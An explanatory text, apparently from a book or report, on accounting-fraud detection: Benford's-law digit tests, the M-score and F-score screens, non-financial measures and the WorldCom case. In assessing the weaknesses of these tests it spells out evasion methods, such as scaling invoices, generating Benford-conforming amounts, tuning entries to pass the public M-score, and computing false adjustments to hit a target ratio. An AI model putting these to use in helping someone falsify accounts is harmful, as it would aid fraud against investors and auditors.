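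They also warn that a handful of false entries will not produce a significant departure, however large their total. The digit count gives each line of the ledger the same weight, so a single false $3 million entry among the chain's 52,000 genuine invoices would change the share of 3s by less than 0.002 percentage points. The test therefore misses frauds that rely on a few large entries. A top-side entry, which head office makes after the period has closed, can change a whole quarter's profit in one line, and WorldCom shifted billions of dollars of costs with relatively few large, often round, entries. A search for large or round amounts is more likely to catch such entries.

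### Digits in whole financial statements

Investors cannot see a company's ledger, but they can count the digits in its published accounts. Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015), in *Financial statement errors*, did this for US companies, using the first digits of the figures on the balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement. Their Financial Statement Divergence (FSD) score is the mean absolute deviation (MAD) of those digits' frequencies from Benford's law, calculated for each company and year. Their sample had 43,332 company-years from 2001 to 2011.

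*A New Tool to Detect Financial Reporting Irregularities* (Amiram, Rouen and Bozanic, 2014), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, reported that 84 per cent of the statements followed the law. The best evidence comes from companies that later corrected their accounts. For the same company and year, the corrected figures were closer to the law than the misstated ones, so differences between companies or between years cannot explain the result. Companies that the SEC named in an Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release, its public notice of an accounting case, had higher scores than others in the two years leading up to the release.

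In *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, Stephen Walker (2021) tested how much this helps in finding fraud. He ranked US companies by several measures in each year from 1993 to 2012 and counted the enforcement cases among the riskiest tenth.

| Ranking measure | Enforcement cases in the top tenth |
|---|---|
| A random tenth (expected) | about 83 |
| FSD score | 90 |
| Four-year sales growth | 175 |
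| F-score, a screening model built from seven accounting variables | 180 |

Statistically, the FSD score did no better than chance. Adding it to the seven variables behind the F-score did not help much either.

Walker also roughly estimated the size of the effect in the 2015 paper's regression. The coefficient on the FSD score was the largest in the table and highly significant, but moving a company from the lower quartile of the score (0.023) to the upper quartile (0.035) lowered its estimated chance of an enforcement case only from 0.205 per cent to 0.127 per cent. The effect is small and the opposite of what the test assumes, since more divergence goes with less risk. Amiram and colleagues attributed the reversal to companies running out of room to manipulate their figures. That may be right, but it makes the score hard to use, because an outsider does not know which stage a company has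 reached.

If a set of accounts contains 100 figures that follow Benford's law, chance alone gives an average MAD of 0.023, the same as the lower quartile. Part of the problem may therefore be that much of the score is noise from counting so few figures.

*Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy* (Cano-Rodríguez, Núñez-Nickel and Licerán-Gutiérrez, 2025) raises a more basic objection. It found that far fewer statements follow the law than earlier work had reported, and showed that a manipulation of any size can raise a statement's divergence score, lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, raising revenue from $2.1 million to $2.9 million changes no first digit. Raising it from $1.9 million to $2.1 million turns a 1 into a 2, which lowers the score if the statement had too many 1s and too few 2s. In the paper's data, groups of companies with presumably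 worse accounting did not have higher scores.

The evidence from corrected accounts still supports the score, but it describes an average over many companies. Walker's ranking and the 2025 results are more relevant to judging one company in one year, and they are discouraging. The score nevertheless became popular. According to *Compared to What?*, Walker's later article on the subject, the 2015 paper won a major accounting award and the data firm AuditAnalytics sells a similar measure.

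More elaborate versions have better reported results. *Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) presents a model that forecasts misreporting from changes in a company's digits over time. In a hold-out sample, its overall accuracy was 73 per cent, and it identified 91 per cent of misreporting companies a year ahead. Suppose it also wrongly flags 27 per cent of honest companies, which would be consistent with that overall accuracy. Enforcement cases made up 0.84 per cent of the company-years in Walker's full sample. At that rate, 10,000 companies would include 84 offenders, and the model would flag 76 of them together with nearly 2,700 honest companies, so fewer than 3 in 100 flagged companies would be offenders.

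### Changes that leave the digits alone

Benford's law does not depend on the unit of measurement. If a set of dollar amounts follows it, the same amounts converted to yen follow it too. Roger Pinkham argued in 1961 that the logarithmic pattern is the only one with this property, called scale invariance, and Hill made the argument more rigorous in 1995. Auditors therefore need no separate benchmark for each currency. But if a company's real sales follow the law, a fraudster can multiply every sale by the same factor and the inflated figures will still pass a digit test.

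Suppose head office raises every one of the chain's 52,000 genuine invoices by 25 per cent. An invoice of $1,700 becomes $2,125 and no longer begins with 1. An invoice of $850 becomes $1,062.50 and now does. After the increase, the amounts that begin with 1 are those that used to begin with anything from 1 up to 1.6, and those that used to begin with 8 or 9:

log₁₀(1.6) + log₁₀(10 ÷ 8) = 20.4% + 9.7% = 30.1%

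Sales rise from $104 million to $130 million, but the share of 1s stays exactly the same, as do the shares of every other digit and of pairs of digits.

If head office raises the cost invoices by 25 per cent as well, the gross margin stays at 40 per cent, and both sets of invoices still pass the digit test.

Copying genuine amounts defeats a digit test as well as scaling does. The bookkeeper who needed 1,500 false invoices could have copied the amounts from 1,500 genuine ones picked at random, and the digits would have matched the rest of the ledger apart from chance variation. Software that searches for duplicates might flag the copies, unless the bookkeeper changed the customer names and raised each amount by a few per cent. Bernard Madoff's staff did something similar when they built false trades from real past share prices.

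Columbia Business School's press release for the FSD score, *Financial Fraud Detection Now as Simple as 1, 2, 3* (2014), made the opposite claim about evasion, describing the score as harder to fool than existing methods because it has no specific relationship to a company's business model. A manager who adjusts revenue to protect a profit ratio may disturb the digits by accident, but one who has heard of the test has a fixed and public target, which is arguably easier to hit than an auditor's private forecast of sales.

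### Whether invented numbers follow the law

The digit test relies on people being bad at making up numbers. Hill tested a simple version of this idea in 1988 by asking students to write six-digit numbers at random. The students somewhat favoured low first digits, but far fewer than 30 per cent of their numbers began with 1.

An accountant who fakes invoices has a different task, because the fakes have to look real. Andreas Diekmann's experiments in *Not the First Digit!* (2007) come closer to this. He asked participants to fabricate regression coefficients, the numbers researchers publish to show how strongly one thing varies with another. Real published coefficients roughly followed Benford's law, but the first digits of the fabricated ones also became steadily rarer from 1 to 9. The second, third and fourth digits fitted the law less well, so Diekmann concluded that tests for fabricated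 coefficients should concentrate on them.

This advice is only partly useful for accounts. Under the law, the second digit is 0 in 12.0 per cent of numbers and 9 in 8.5 per cent, and from the third digit on the shares are almost equal. People who invent numbers tend to overuse certain digits, and comparing their numbers with these shares could expose that. But some digits are also more common in genuine prices. The furniture chain may charge $499 for a chair and $1,950 for a sofa, so its genuine invoices would have many 9s, 5s and 0s in the later positions. Diekmann's approach probably works better on measured quantities, such as weights or meter readings, than on prices that people set.

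### Entries made by machine

This psychology doesn't apply if a computer makes up the amounts. A spreadsheet can draw a random number x evenly between 2 and 4 and calculate 10 to the power x. The resulting amounts range from $100 to $10,000 and follow Benford's law in every digit, apart from rounding to the cent. The formula fits in one cell and would have worked in a 1980s spreadsheet.

The amount in a fake journal entry (the record of a single posting to the ledger) is easier to invent than the other details. The accounts, the date and the person who made the posting have to form a combination that occurs in the real business. *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (Schreyer et al., 2019) showed how a neural network could produce such combinations. The network learns from a company's real entries which features vary together, then generates new entries. In the paper's scenario,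 an insider uses these to replace suspicious entries or surround them with ordinary-looking ones, so that the auditor's software is less likely to flag them.

Schreyer and colleagues said research on such attacks was still at an early stage, and they targeted audit software in general rather than the first-digit count. But a generator that has learned the company's own pattern of amounts should also reproduce its digit frequencies, even if the insider using it doesn't know Benford's law.

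## Screening models that combine several ratios

In Kinney's simulation of planted errors, the pattern across several ratios was more informative than any single ratio. Screening models apply the same idea to published accounts by combining several ratios into one score of how likely manipulation is. An investor or regulator can use the score to rank thousands of companies without seeing their ledgers. The weights come from past frauds, unlike a digit score, which relies on a theoretical pattern.

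### How researchers build a screen

Building a screening model starts with a list of companies known to have manipulated their accounts, usually taken from SEC enforcement releases. Messod Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, also included some companies whose accounts the press had questioned. *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (Dechow, Ge and colleagues, 2011) reports that his 1997 model used 64 manipulators. For the 1999 version, he compared manipulators with 2,332 other companies from the same industries and years.

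The researcher then calculates the same ratios for both groups and fits a weight to each. Beneish used a probit model, in which

chance of manipulation = Φ(score)

where the score is a weighted sum of the ratios and Φ is again the normal distribution function. As the CFA Institute (2013) explains, the fitting procedure finds the weights that make the observed sample most probable.

The last step is to choose a cut-off score. A lower cut-off catches more manipulators but also flags more honest companies, so the choice depends on how much each error costs. Beneish's usual cut-off is −1.78, which corresponds to a manipulation probability of about 0.0375. At that probability, flagging a company breaks even if missing a manipulator costs about 26 times as much as a false alarm.

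### The M-score

Beneish published the eight-variable M-score in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999). Seven of the variables are indexes that compare this year with last year, and a value of 1 means no change.

| Variable | Calculation | What it should catch | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRI | Receivable days, this year ÷ last year | Sales booked early or invented | 0.920 |
| GMI | Gross margin, last year ÷ this year | Falling margins, a motive | 0.528 |
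| AQI | Share of assets that are neither current assets nor property and equipment, this year ÷ last year | Costs recorded as assets | 0.404 |
| SGI | Sales, this year ÷ last year | Fast growth, which managers may feel pressure to keep up | 0.892 |
| DEPI | Depreciation rate, last year ÷ this year | Slower depreciation, which raises profit | 0.115 |
| SGAI | Overheads as a share of sales, this year ÷ last year | Rising costs, a motive | −0.172 |
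| TATA | (Profit − cash from operations) ÷ total assets | Profit without cash behind it | 4.679 |
| LVGI | Debts as a share of assets, this year ÷ last year | Rising debt, a motive | −0.327 |

Current assets are cash and things that should soon become cash, such as receivables and stock. The gap between profit and operating cash in TATA goes by the name of accruals. To get the score, multiply each variable by its weight, add up the eight results and subtract a constant:

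M = Σ (weight × variable) − 4.840

Beneish (2023) still uses these weights in his conference slides *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*.

Some of the fitted weights contradict the reasons for including the variables. Rising overheads and debt lower the score, although both are supposed to be motives for manipulation. Dechow and colleagues name five of the eight variables as important in Beneish's results, leaving out depreciation, overheads and debt.

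The furniture chain can serve as an example. Suppose that last year it had assets of $50 million, debts of $25 million and overheads of $25 million, and that a tenth of its assets were neither current assets nor property and equipment. In the true accounts everything grows by 4 per cent, and profit is $1 million less than cash from operations. Head office then invents sales on credit, with no matching costs. (The example ignores tax.)

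| | True accounts | $3m of invented sales | $6m of invented sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRI | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| GMI | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| AQI | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| SGI | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| DEPI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SGAI | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| TATA | −0.019 | 0.036 | 0.086 |
| LVGI | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| M-score | −2.53 | −2.04 | −1.57 |
| Estimated probability | 0.6% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

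The $3 million fraud leaves the M-score below the cut-off of −1.78, and head office would have to invent about $4.6 million of sales before the score flagged the chain. Almost all of the rise in the score comes from DSRI and TATA, which both increase because of the same false receivable. The gross margin index falls, which lowers the score, because sales without costs make the margin look better.

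### The F-score and machine learning

Dechow and colleagues built the F-score from a larger sample of 494 company-years with misstatements that led to SEC action and 132,967 others, from 1979 to 2002. The main version has seven variables: accruals, the changes in receivables, inventory, cash sales and return on assets, the share of "soft" assets (anything except cash, property and equipment), and whether the company issued shares or debt. The model turns these into a probability of misstatement and divides it by the average rate, 0.37 per cent, so a score of 1 means average risk. Enron's accounts for 2000 have a high score, 2.76, but this corresponds to a probability of only about 1 per cent.

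Two of the seven variables affect the F-score much more than the rest. Moving the share of soft assets from its lower to its upper quartile, with the other variables at their averages, adds 0.60 to the score, and issuing securities adds 0.56. The same move in receivables adds 0.10. The score therefore depends a good deal on the kind of company being tested, and many honest companies have a high share of soft assets and issue securities.

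Machine learning can look for more complicated patterns. *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2020) used 28 raw figures from the accounts instead of ratios. Its model was an ensemble, which combines many simple models into one. The model was trained on earlier years and applied to each year from 2003 to 2008, flagging the riskiest 1 per cent of companies. Of the company-years it flagged, 16 (4.5 per cent) involved fraud.

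Walker (2021) reran the code for his *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning in the Detection of Accounting Fraud*. A fraud that lasts several years can put the same company in both the training and the test data, so the model may recognise the company rather than the fraud. Bao and colleagues had tried to prevent this by relabelling the earlier years of such cases as honest. But they had given 17 cases two identification numbers each, so the code treated each case as two frauds and left the earlier years labelled as fraud. Ten of the 16 hits came from these cases. With the original numbers restored, the hits fell to 9 and the share of correct flags to 2.5 per cent, slightly below the 2.63 per cent that the 2020 paper reported for a simple model based on earlier research.

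Bao and colleagues told Walker that they had split a case when missing data left a gap between its years, and they published a reply in the same journal. This explains the numbering, but the model can still recognise the company despite the gap. Walker's later ranking, described in the section on digit tests, also showed little advantage in complexity, since sales growth alone did almost as well as the F-score.

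Researchers continue to add measures to these models. Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *Catch me if you can*, combine the F-score with a measure based on Benford's law and report better accuracy than with either alone.

### How many honest companies a screen flags

The 1999 article on the M-score reports that the model identified about half of the manipulators before the public found out. Dechow and colleagues give both error rates for the F-score.

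| F-score cut-off | Misstating company-years flagged | Other company-years flagged | False alarms for each misstatement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 69% | 36% | 142 |
| 1.85 | about 32% | 10% | about 84 |
| 2.45 | 19% | 5% | 72 |

These rates do not seem to come from overfitting. When Dechow and colleagues fitted a longer version of the model to data up to 1998 and tested it on 1999 to 2002, it caught 74 per cent of the misstatements and wrongly flagged 38 per cent of the cases without a misstatement.

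The last column follows from the other two and the base rate. If p is the share of company-years with a misstatement, then

false alarms per hit = (false-alarm rate ÷ hit rate) × (1 − p) ÷ p

With p at 0.37 per cent, the final factor is 269, the number of honest company-years for each misstating one. Picking companies at random would therefore raise 269 false alarms for each hit. Using the F-score with a cut-off of 1 reduces that to 142, which roughly doubles the odds that a flagged company-year is misstated. For one false alarm per hit at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 36 per cent to about 0.25 per cent.

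Overall accuracy hides this problem. Beneish has claimed about 83 per cent correct classification for the M-score, against 64 per cent for the F-score, but a screen that flagged no companies would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* applied a looser cut-off of −2.2 to 25,468 Greek companies and classed 8,486, a third, as likely manipulators. Given the error rates of such models, a large share of the flagged companies were probably honest.

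### What the errors cost

*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compares seven models from the point of view of auditors, investors and regulators. According to Beneish's slides, catching a fraud saves the auditor $156 million on average, and a false alarm costs $1.2 million. A screen therefore pays for itself if it raises fewer than 130 false alarms for each fraud it catches.

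In the slides' example, a model catches 70 per cent of about 310 fraudulent companies and wrongly flags 40 per cent of about 136,000 honest observations. That gives 217 frauds caught and 54,400 false alarms, or about 250 false alarms per fraud caught. The auditors would save $34 billion by catching the frauds and spend $65 billion on the false alarms. The average saving depends on a few enormous frauds. With the median saving of $6.5 million per fraud caught and the median cost of $0.3 million per false alarm, the break-even point falls to about 22 false alarms per fraud caught.

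Beneish and Vorst found all seven models too costly for auditors, even among companies where misreporting was more likely. Several were worthwhile for regulators, whose costs are lower because they can open only a limited number of investigations. For investors, only the M-score and, at higher cut-offs, the F-score gave a net benefit. Beneish invented the M-score, so the comparison would be more convincing if someone independent repeated it. The result for investors is still plausible, because an investor can respond to a flag by buying something else.

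Auditors had reached a similar view in practice. Beneish says that from 1999 he discussed fraud models with auditors and lawyers at Andersen, which audited Enron, and at two other large firms. They worried about litigation over false alarms and were unwilling to use a model unless it raised fewer of them. He tried to reduce the M-score's false alarms but failed, because every change that improved detection also produced more of them.

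### Famous frauds, caught and missed

Beneish's slides also score several well-known frauds, using accounts for years before each one came to light.

| Company and year of accounts | M-score | Flagged at −1.78 | Accruals ÷ assets (TATA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satyam, India, 2006 | −1.35 | Yes | 0.305 |
| Satyam, 2007 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.059 |
| Satyam, 2008 | −1.84 | No | 0.016 |
| Kangmei Pharmaceuticals, China, 2017 | −1.11 | Yes | 0.108 |
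| Wirecard, Germany, 2017 | −1.16 | Yes | 0.200 |
| WorldCom, United States, 2001 | −2.65 | No | 0.025 |
| Carillion, Britain, 2016 | −2.11 | No | 0.017 |

Beneish picked these cases to illustrate a talk, so they can't be used to estimate the model's hit rate. One of the successes, Satyam, was also partly luck. Its asset quality index was 7.04 in 2007, after 0.04 the year before, which looks like a rebound from an unusually low figure. If the index had been 1, Satyam's score would have been −1.74, barely over the cut-off.

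In all three misses, accruals were close to zero, so reported profit was about equal to reported cash from operations. This happened at WorldCom because it recorded running costs as equipment, so the payments counted as investment and operating cash flow rose along with profit. The asset quality index also missed the false equipment, because it leaves out property and equipment. Carillion's receivable days rose by a fifth, which is a warning sign, but the other variables did not add enough to the score to reach the cut-off.

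A false bank balance has the same effect on accruals. Suppose the furniture chain's head office invents $6 million of sales and records that the customers have already paid, so the false asset is now cash instead of a receivable. DSRI falls to 0.95, TATA returns to about −0.02, and the M-score drops from −1.57 to −2.56, which is slightly better than the score of the true accounts.

### Learning only from frauds that came out

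The SEC has a limited budget and tends to pursue cases with strong evidence, often after the company has corrected its accounts or the press has raised questions. Dechow and colleagues point out that the SEC may also favour cases where the share price collapsed. The data have other faults. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) compared four popular databases with 1,099 hand-collected SEC cases. The databases omitted most of the relevant announcements, and most of the events they included were unrelated to financial fraud.

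Undetected frauds shrink the sample of known frauds and are also counted as honest companies, so the fitting procedure treats their ratios as normal. If managers who keep their figures consistent are less likely to be caught, the weights will mostly reflect frauds by careless managers. The published hit rates have the same bias, and Dechow and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test their model on misstatements the SEC never found.

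Undetected fraud also means that some apparent false alarms are correct. If there were two uncaught misstatements for every one in the F-score sample, and the model flagged them at the same rate, false alarms per hit at a cut-off of 1 would fall from 142 to 47. Nobody knows the true multiple. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* notes that researchers have used these same models to estimate it, which is somewhat circular when the models learned only from detected cases.

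### Formulas that anyone can use

Anyone can calculate the M-score in a spreadsheet, and Beneish's university offers an online calculator. A finance director can therefore test false entries before making them and keep a version that scores below −1.78. The F-score is harder to manipulate this way, at least where it depends on the kind of assets a company owns.

None of the studies above tests whether managers do this, and the indirect evidence is thin. Beneish says the M-score has had a very good record in the 20 years since publication, which would be surprising if many managers had learned to beat it. *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* (Beneish, Lee and Nichols, 2013) also found that companies with high M-scores later earned lower share returns. But a record of detected frauds cannot show whether managers do this, because a manager who adjusted the accounts to pass the formula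 and was never caught would be counted as honest.

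## Checking accounts against measures outside the ledger

When the furniture chain's head office raised every sales and cost invoice by 25 per cent, the gross margin and the digit counts stayed normal. Recorded sales rose from $100 million to $130 million, although true sales grew by only 4 per cent. But a chain that really sold 30 per cent more furniture would normally need more shop assistants, drivers and floor space. If this one had 500 employees last year and has 520 now, its recorded sales per employee have risen from $200,000 to $250,000, and an auditor would want an explanation for the increase.

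Non-financial measures, such as floor space, electricity use and the number of employees, shops, patents and customers, are recorded outside the accounts and should grow roughly in line with sales. The finance department does not keep all of these records. For example, the personnel department counts staff, the patent office lists patents, and the power company reads the meter. To get false sales past a comparison with these figures, head office would have to change records that other people hold.

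### Revenue growth minus physical growth

The best-known test of this idea is by Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009), in *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*. They calculated

gap = revenue growth − growth in the non-financial measure

For the furniture chain, the gap between sales and employees is 30 − 4 = 26 percentage points.

The companies in their fraud sample had all been charged by the SEC with falsifying revenue in at least one annual report. Students on auditing courses at three universities chose a competitor with no known fraud for each company and collected the non-financial data. The researchers measured growth from the year before the fraud to its first year. They analysed the number of employees separately from measures of capacity, such as the number of shops or the amount of warehouse space.

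*Failing The Sniff Test*, a press release from Brazel's university, NC State, gives the main figures. The employee comparison covered 110 companies that committed fraud between 1994 and 2002 and 110 that did not. Revenue grew about 4 percentage points faster than staff at the honest companies and 20 points faster at the fraudulent ones. The capacity comparison used 50 companies of each kind, and the gap between revenue growth and capacity growth was also significantly wider at the fraudulent companies. The gap remained a significant indicator of fraud when the researchers added other known signs to the model.

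These companies published their headcount and revenue in the same annual filing, so they could have falsified both, but most apparently did not. Brazel told the Journal of Accountancy that people who inflate revenue "don't cover their tracks with the nonfinancial measures". That may be less true of frauds the SEC never found, and it is not true of every known fraud. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain, invented operating data to go with its invented sales.

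A difference in averages is also weak evidence of how well the gap distinguishes fraudulent companies from honest ones. Suppose gaps are normally distributed around 4 points at honest companies and 20 at fraudulent ones, with a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups. An auditor who flags every gap above 20 points catches half the frauds and wrongly flags about 5 per cent of honest companies. At the F-score sample's misstatement rate of 0.37 per cent, the auditor would raise about 30 false alarms for each fraud found. If the standard deviation were 20 points, there would be about 114 false alarms per fraud found. This problem is hard to see in a matched sample because half of its companies are frauds.

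Like a trend test, the gap is most useful in the first year of a fraud, which is the year Brazel and colleagues studied. If the chain's head office keeps inflating sales by the same 25 per cent, the gap disappears the next year, but sales per employee stay at $250,000. From then on, an auditor learns more by comparing sales per employee with competitors' figures than by comparing growth rates.

### Whether auditors notice the gap

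The annual reports contained the evidence, but auditors often don't look at it. *Auditors' Reactions to Inconsistencies between Financial and Nonfinancial Measures* (Brazel, Jones and Prawitt, 2014) reports two experiments in which auditors were given a case with a planted inconsistency of this kind. Only a minority used the non-financial measures, and the auditors generally missed the inconsistency. A high risk of fraud did not by itself make them pay more attention to the measures.

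Auditors who received an effective prompt responded appropriately to the inconsistency, relying more on the non-financial measures and changing their expectation of the account balance. The prompt had a stronger effect when auditors had assessed the risk of fraud as high. The auditors seem to have been able to interpret the inconsistency once they looked at it, so an audit firm could get much of the benefit by adding a comparison between the accounts and non-financial measures to its standard programme.

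Experience may help as well. Brazel (2018), in *Do Auditors and Audit Committees Lower Fraud Risk by Constraining Inconsistencies*, reports that auditors with more industry expertise and longer tenure are less often found at companies with large gaps. The same holds for longer-serving chairs of audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit. This is only a correlation, and it could partly arise because steady companies keep their auditors and directors longer.

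An auditor who notices a gap still has to decide to pursue it. In NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021), Brazel says scepticism takes "the smarts to identify red flags, and the guts to investigate them". The study behind that release found that auditors are discouraged from being sceptical. A plausible reason is that most gaps have innocent causes, and an auditor who spends two days confirming one has used up the budget without finding a problem.

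Managers are unlikely to point out red flags that auditors miss. NC State (2020) describes an experiment in which 204 financial managers at companies in Italy received a similar mixture of financial and non-financial information. Brazel afterwards advised auditors, investors and regulators to find red flags themselves rather than rely on management. He added that this could be difficult, because research suggests that many of these outsiders are worse than financial managers at detecting them.

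### Electricity use

The headcount in an annual report is an imperfect check because the company supplies it. In *Detecting Financial Misreporting with Real Production Activity*, Allee, Baik and Roh (2021) used data from an independent body on the electricity consumption of individual Korean companies from 2006 to 2014. They calculated a "growth wedge", which is revenue growth minus growth in electricity use.

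Companies with a wider wedge were more likely to restate their accounts, receive a qualified opinion (the auditor states a reservation), and face enforcement by regulators. They also had more discretionary revenue and accruals, meaning the portions of each that a statistical model cannot explain by the company's ordinary business. The wedge provided information beyond the company characteristics and warning signs that earlier researchers had used.

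An auditor can see a client's electricity bills but not its competitors', which could have limited the method to research. Allee and colleagues therefore also compared each company with its own past and with its industry without using other companies' electricity data, and their findings held.

A company can't easily change the power supplier's meter readings. It could raise them by running machines for no purpose, but it would have to pay for the power. Forging a copy of the bill is much cheaper, so the auditor should get the reading from the supplier instead of accepting a copy from the company.

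Electricity use is a better check on some businesses' accounts than on others. A steelworks uses more power when it makes more steel, and an AI developer uses more when it runs more computing. A furniture chain's shops use about the same amount whether they sell five tables a day or ten. The number of deliveries would predict the chain's sales far better, but the chain counts those itself, so they are not an outside measure.

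### Growth in the rest of the industry

A client also cannot control other companies' sales. Brazel, Jones and Lian (2020), in *Auditor Use of Benchmarks to Assess Fraud Risk*, compared these sales with the other benchmarks that auditing standards mention. They surveyed 30 auditing professionals about which benchmarks they used, then tested the benchmarks on 429 fraud cases that the SEC documented between 1994 and 2014 and on listed companies with no known fraud.

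The surveyed auditors relied most on two comparisons within the client's own statements, including this year's revenue with last year's. According to NC State's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*, neither was a good indicator of fraud, and in some years they did not work at all. Industry data, non-financial measures and cash flows all did better. The best indicator was the company's revenue growth minus its industry's. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* reports that this difference was 17.2 per cent for fraudulent companies and 4.8 per cent for the others, and that only 40 per cent of the auditors used industry data at the planning stage.

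The summary also gives a figure of 3.7 per cent for revenue growth minus employee growth, but does not make clear which companies it describes. If it is the extra gap at fraudulent companies, it is far smaller than the 16 points in the 2009 study. The later study did not match each fraud with a chosen competitor, which might explain part of the difference. Either way, the 2009 study's comparison of 20 points at fraudulent companies with 4 at competitors probably overstates the difference an auditor would see in practice.

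The industry result also calls for some caution, because sales growth alone did almost as well as the F-score in Walker's ranking. Subtracting the industry's growth leaves much of that ranking unchanged, so the benchmark may work largely because fraudulent companies report fast growth. Companies with a successful new product also report fast growth.

The study did find that when revenue fell across a whole industry, some companies falsified theirs to avoid reporting the decline, a pattern that checking sales growth alone would miss. A company that reports flat sales in such a year looks normal compared with its own past but stands out from its competitors. In a good year, comparison with the industry can hide fraud. If the furniture trade grows by 15 per cent and the chain does not grow at all, head office can invent $15 million of sales and match the industry exactly.

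### What makes a measure a strong check

A measure is a strong check on the accounts to the extent that someone else records it, it is hard to falsify, and it is closely tied to the accounts. A measure that does very badly on any one of these is weak, even if it does well on the others. The ranking below, strongest first, is a judgement and would change with the business.

| Measure | Who records it | What it takes to falsify it | Link to sales |
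|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by a factory | The power supplier | Paying for wasted power, or forging the supplier's records | Fairly tight |
| Number of shops | The company, but anyone can visit them | Renting real premises, or listing false addresses | Fairly tight for a retailer |
| Industry sales growth | Other companies | Almost impossible for one company | Loose |
| Employees | The company | Changing a number, or also the payroll if the auditor checks it | Moderate |
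| Patents | The patent office | Filing real applications and waiting | Very loose |
| Customers or orders | The company | Adding lines to a database | Tight |

Customer numbers rank last even though they are the most closely linked to sales. Sales roughly equal orders multiplied by the average price, so an accurate order count leaves little room for invented sales. But the same company keeps both records, and someone who can invent a sale can usually invent the order too. Patents are harder to invent because the patent office keeps the register, but their link to sales is weak, since a new patent might have an effect in five years or never.

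A measure is harder to falsify when the auditor checks it against other records. If the auditor only reads the headcount in the annual report, the furniture chain can claim 650 employees just by typing the number. If the auditor also divides the wage bill by the headcount, average pay will look too low unless head office inflates wages as well, which reduces the false profit. If the auditor then compares the payroll with tax records, the chain has to register 130 imaginary people and perhaps pay tax on them.

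The tightness of the link determines how much false revenue can pass even when the measure is honest. If the auditor accepts a gap of up to T points, recorded sales pass as long as

recorded sales growth ≤ growth in the measure + T

If staff grew by 4 per cent and the auditor tolerates a gap of 10 points, the chain can report sales growth of 14 per cent, adding $10 million of false sales to the true $104 million. Head office can do this without falsifying the headcount, as long as it knows roughly what the auditor will accept. An unfalsified outside measure therefore limits the size of the fraud but does not rule it out, and the limit is low only if the auditor can use a small tolerance.

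### Prices, productivity and outsourcing

Honest companies make a small T hard to defend. Sales are price times units sold, so the gap between sales and staff is approximately

gap ≈ growth in prices + growth in units sold per employee

Either can rise without fraud. Suppose the chain, with honest accounts this time, raises its prices by 6 per cent and sells 4 per cent more furniture, so its sales rise by about 10 per cent. It also moves 60 drivers off its payroll by hiring a contractor to make its deliveries, and ends the year with 460 employees, 8 per cent fewer than last year. The gap is 18 points, close to the average for the fraudulent companies in the 2009 study.

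Comparing the company with its competitors removes part of this problem. If higher timber prices make furniture more expensive everywhere, or all the chains adopt the same warehouse software, all their gaps widen. The honest companies' average gap of 4 points presumably includes some inflation and productivity growth. But the comparison does not remove the effect of a decision that only one company makes, such as outsourcing its deliveries.

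Adding more measures helps less than it might appear to, because one business decision can change several of them at once. A manufacturer that closes its factory and buys finished goods from a supplier will report fewer employees, less floor space and lower electricity use in the same year. An auditor who counted these as three separate warnings would overstate the evidence of a problem.

The objection is serious for an investor who has only the published figures, and it is the main reason a wide gap should not count as proof. It is less serious for an auditor, because a true innocent explanation would have left records the auditor can check. If the chain really outsourced its deliveries, a contractor invoiced it and received payment, and the auditor can ask that contractor how many deliveries it made. That count is also more closely linked to sales than the headcount was, and it comes from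 a company with its own reasons to count deliveries correctly.

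## Adjusting real accounts to a target ratio

WorldCom had a real telephone network, customers and bills. Its finance managers overstated its results by moving costs around in the accounts, so they did not need to invent customers or forge bank statements. Each quarter, they chose the amount to move that would keep one closely watched ratio at its usual level.

WorldCom had grown in the 1990s by buying other companies, including MCI in 1998, which had more than two and a half times its revenue. By 2000 the acquisitions had stopped and the industry was heading into a slump. In June 2002 WorldCom announced that its accounts were false, and it filed for bankruptcy within a month. Three new directors then led an investigation, and their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) identified more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries, about $7.3 billion of which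 reduced a single expense.

### Line costs and the 42 per cent target

That expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data from end to end, including fees to other telephone companies. Line costs made up about half of WorldCom's total expenses, so managers and outside analysts tracked them as a share of revenue. Throughout 2001 the company told investors that the share was steady at about 42 per cent. Beresford and colleagues concluded that the true share typically exceeded 50 per cent, although staff who calculated it for an internal report in the second half of 2001 got 48 to 51 per cent.

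The true ratio could be expected to rise, because WorldCom had signed long fixed-price leases for network capacity that its customers turned out not to need, while competition forced it to charge less. If prices fall by 10 per cent and traffic and costs stay the same, a ratio of 42 per cent rises to 46.7 per cent.

Anyone who wants to report a particular ratio can work backwards from it to the size of the false entry:

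adjustment = true line costs − target ratio × revenue

Suppose a company has quarterly revenue of $10 billion and line costs of $5 billion, and its target is to keep line costs at 42 per cent of revenue. It can report line costs of only $4.2 billion, so it has to remove $800 million.

| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Line costs | $5.0bn | $4.2bn |
| Other costs | $5.2bn | $5.2bn |
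| Pre-tax result | −$0.2bn | $0.6bn |
| Line costs as a share of revenue | 50% | 42% |

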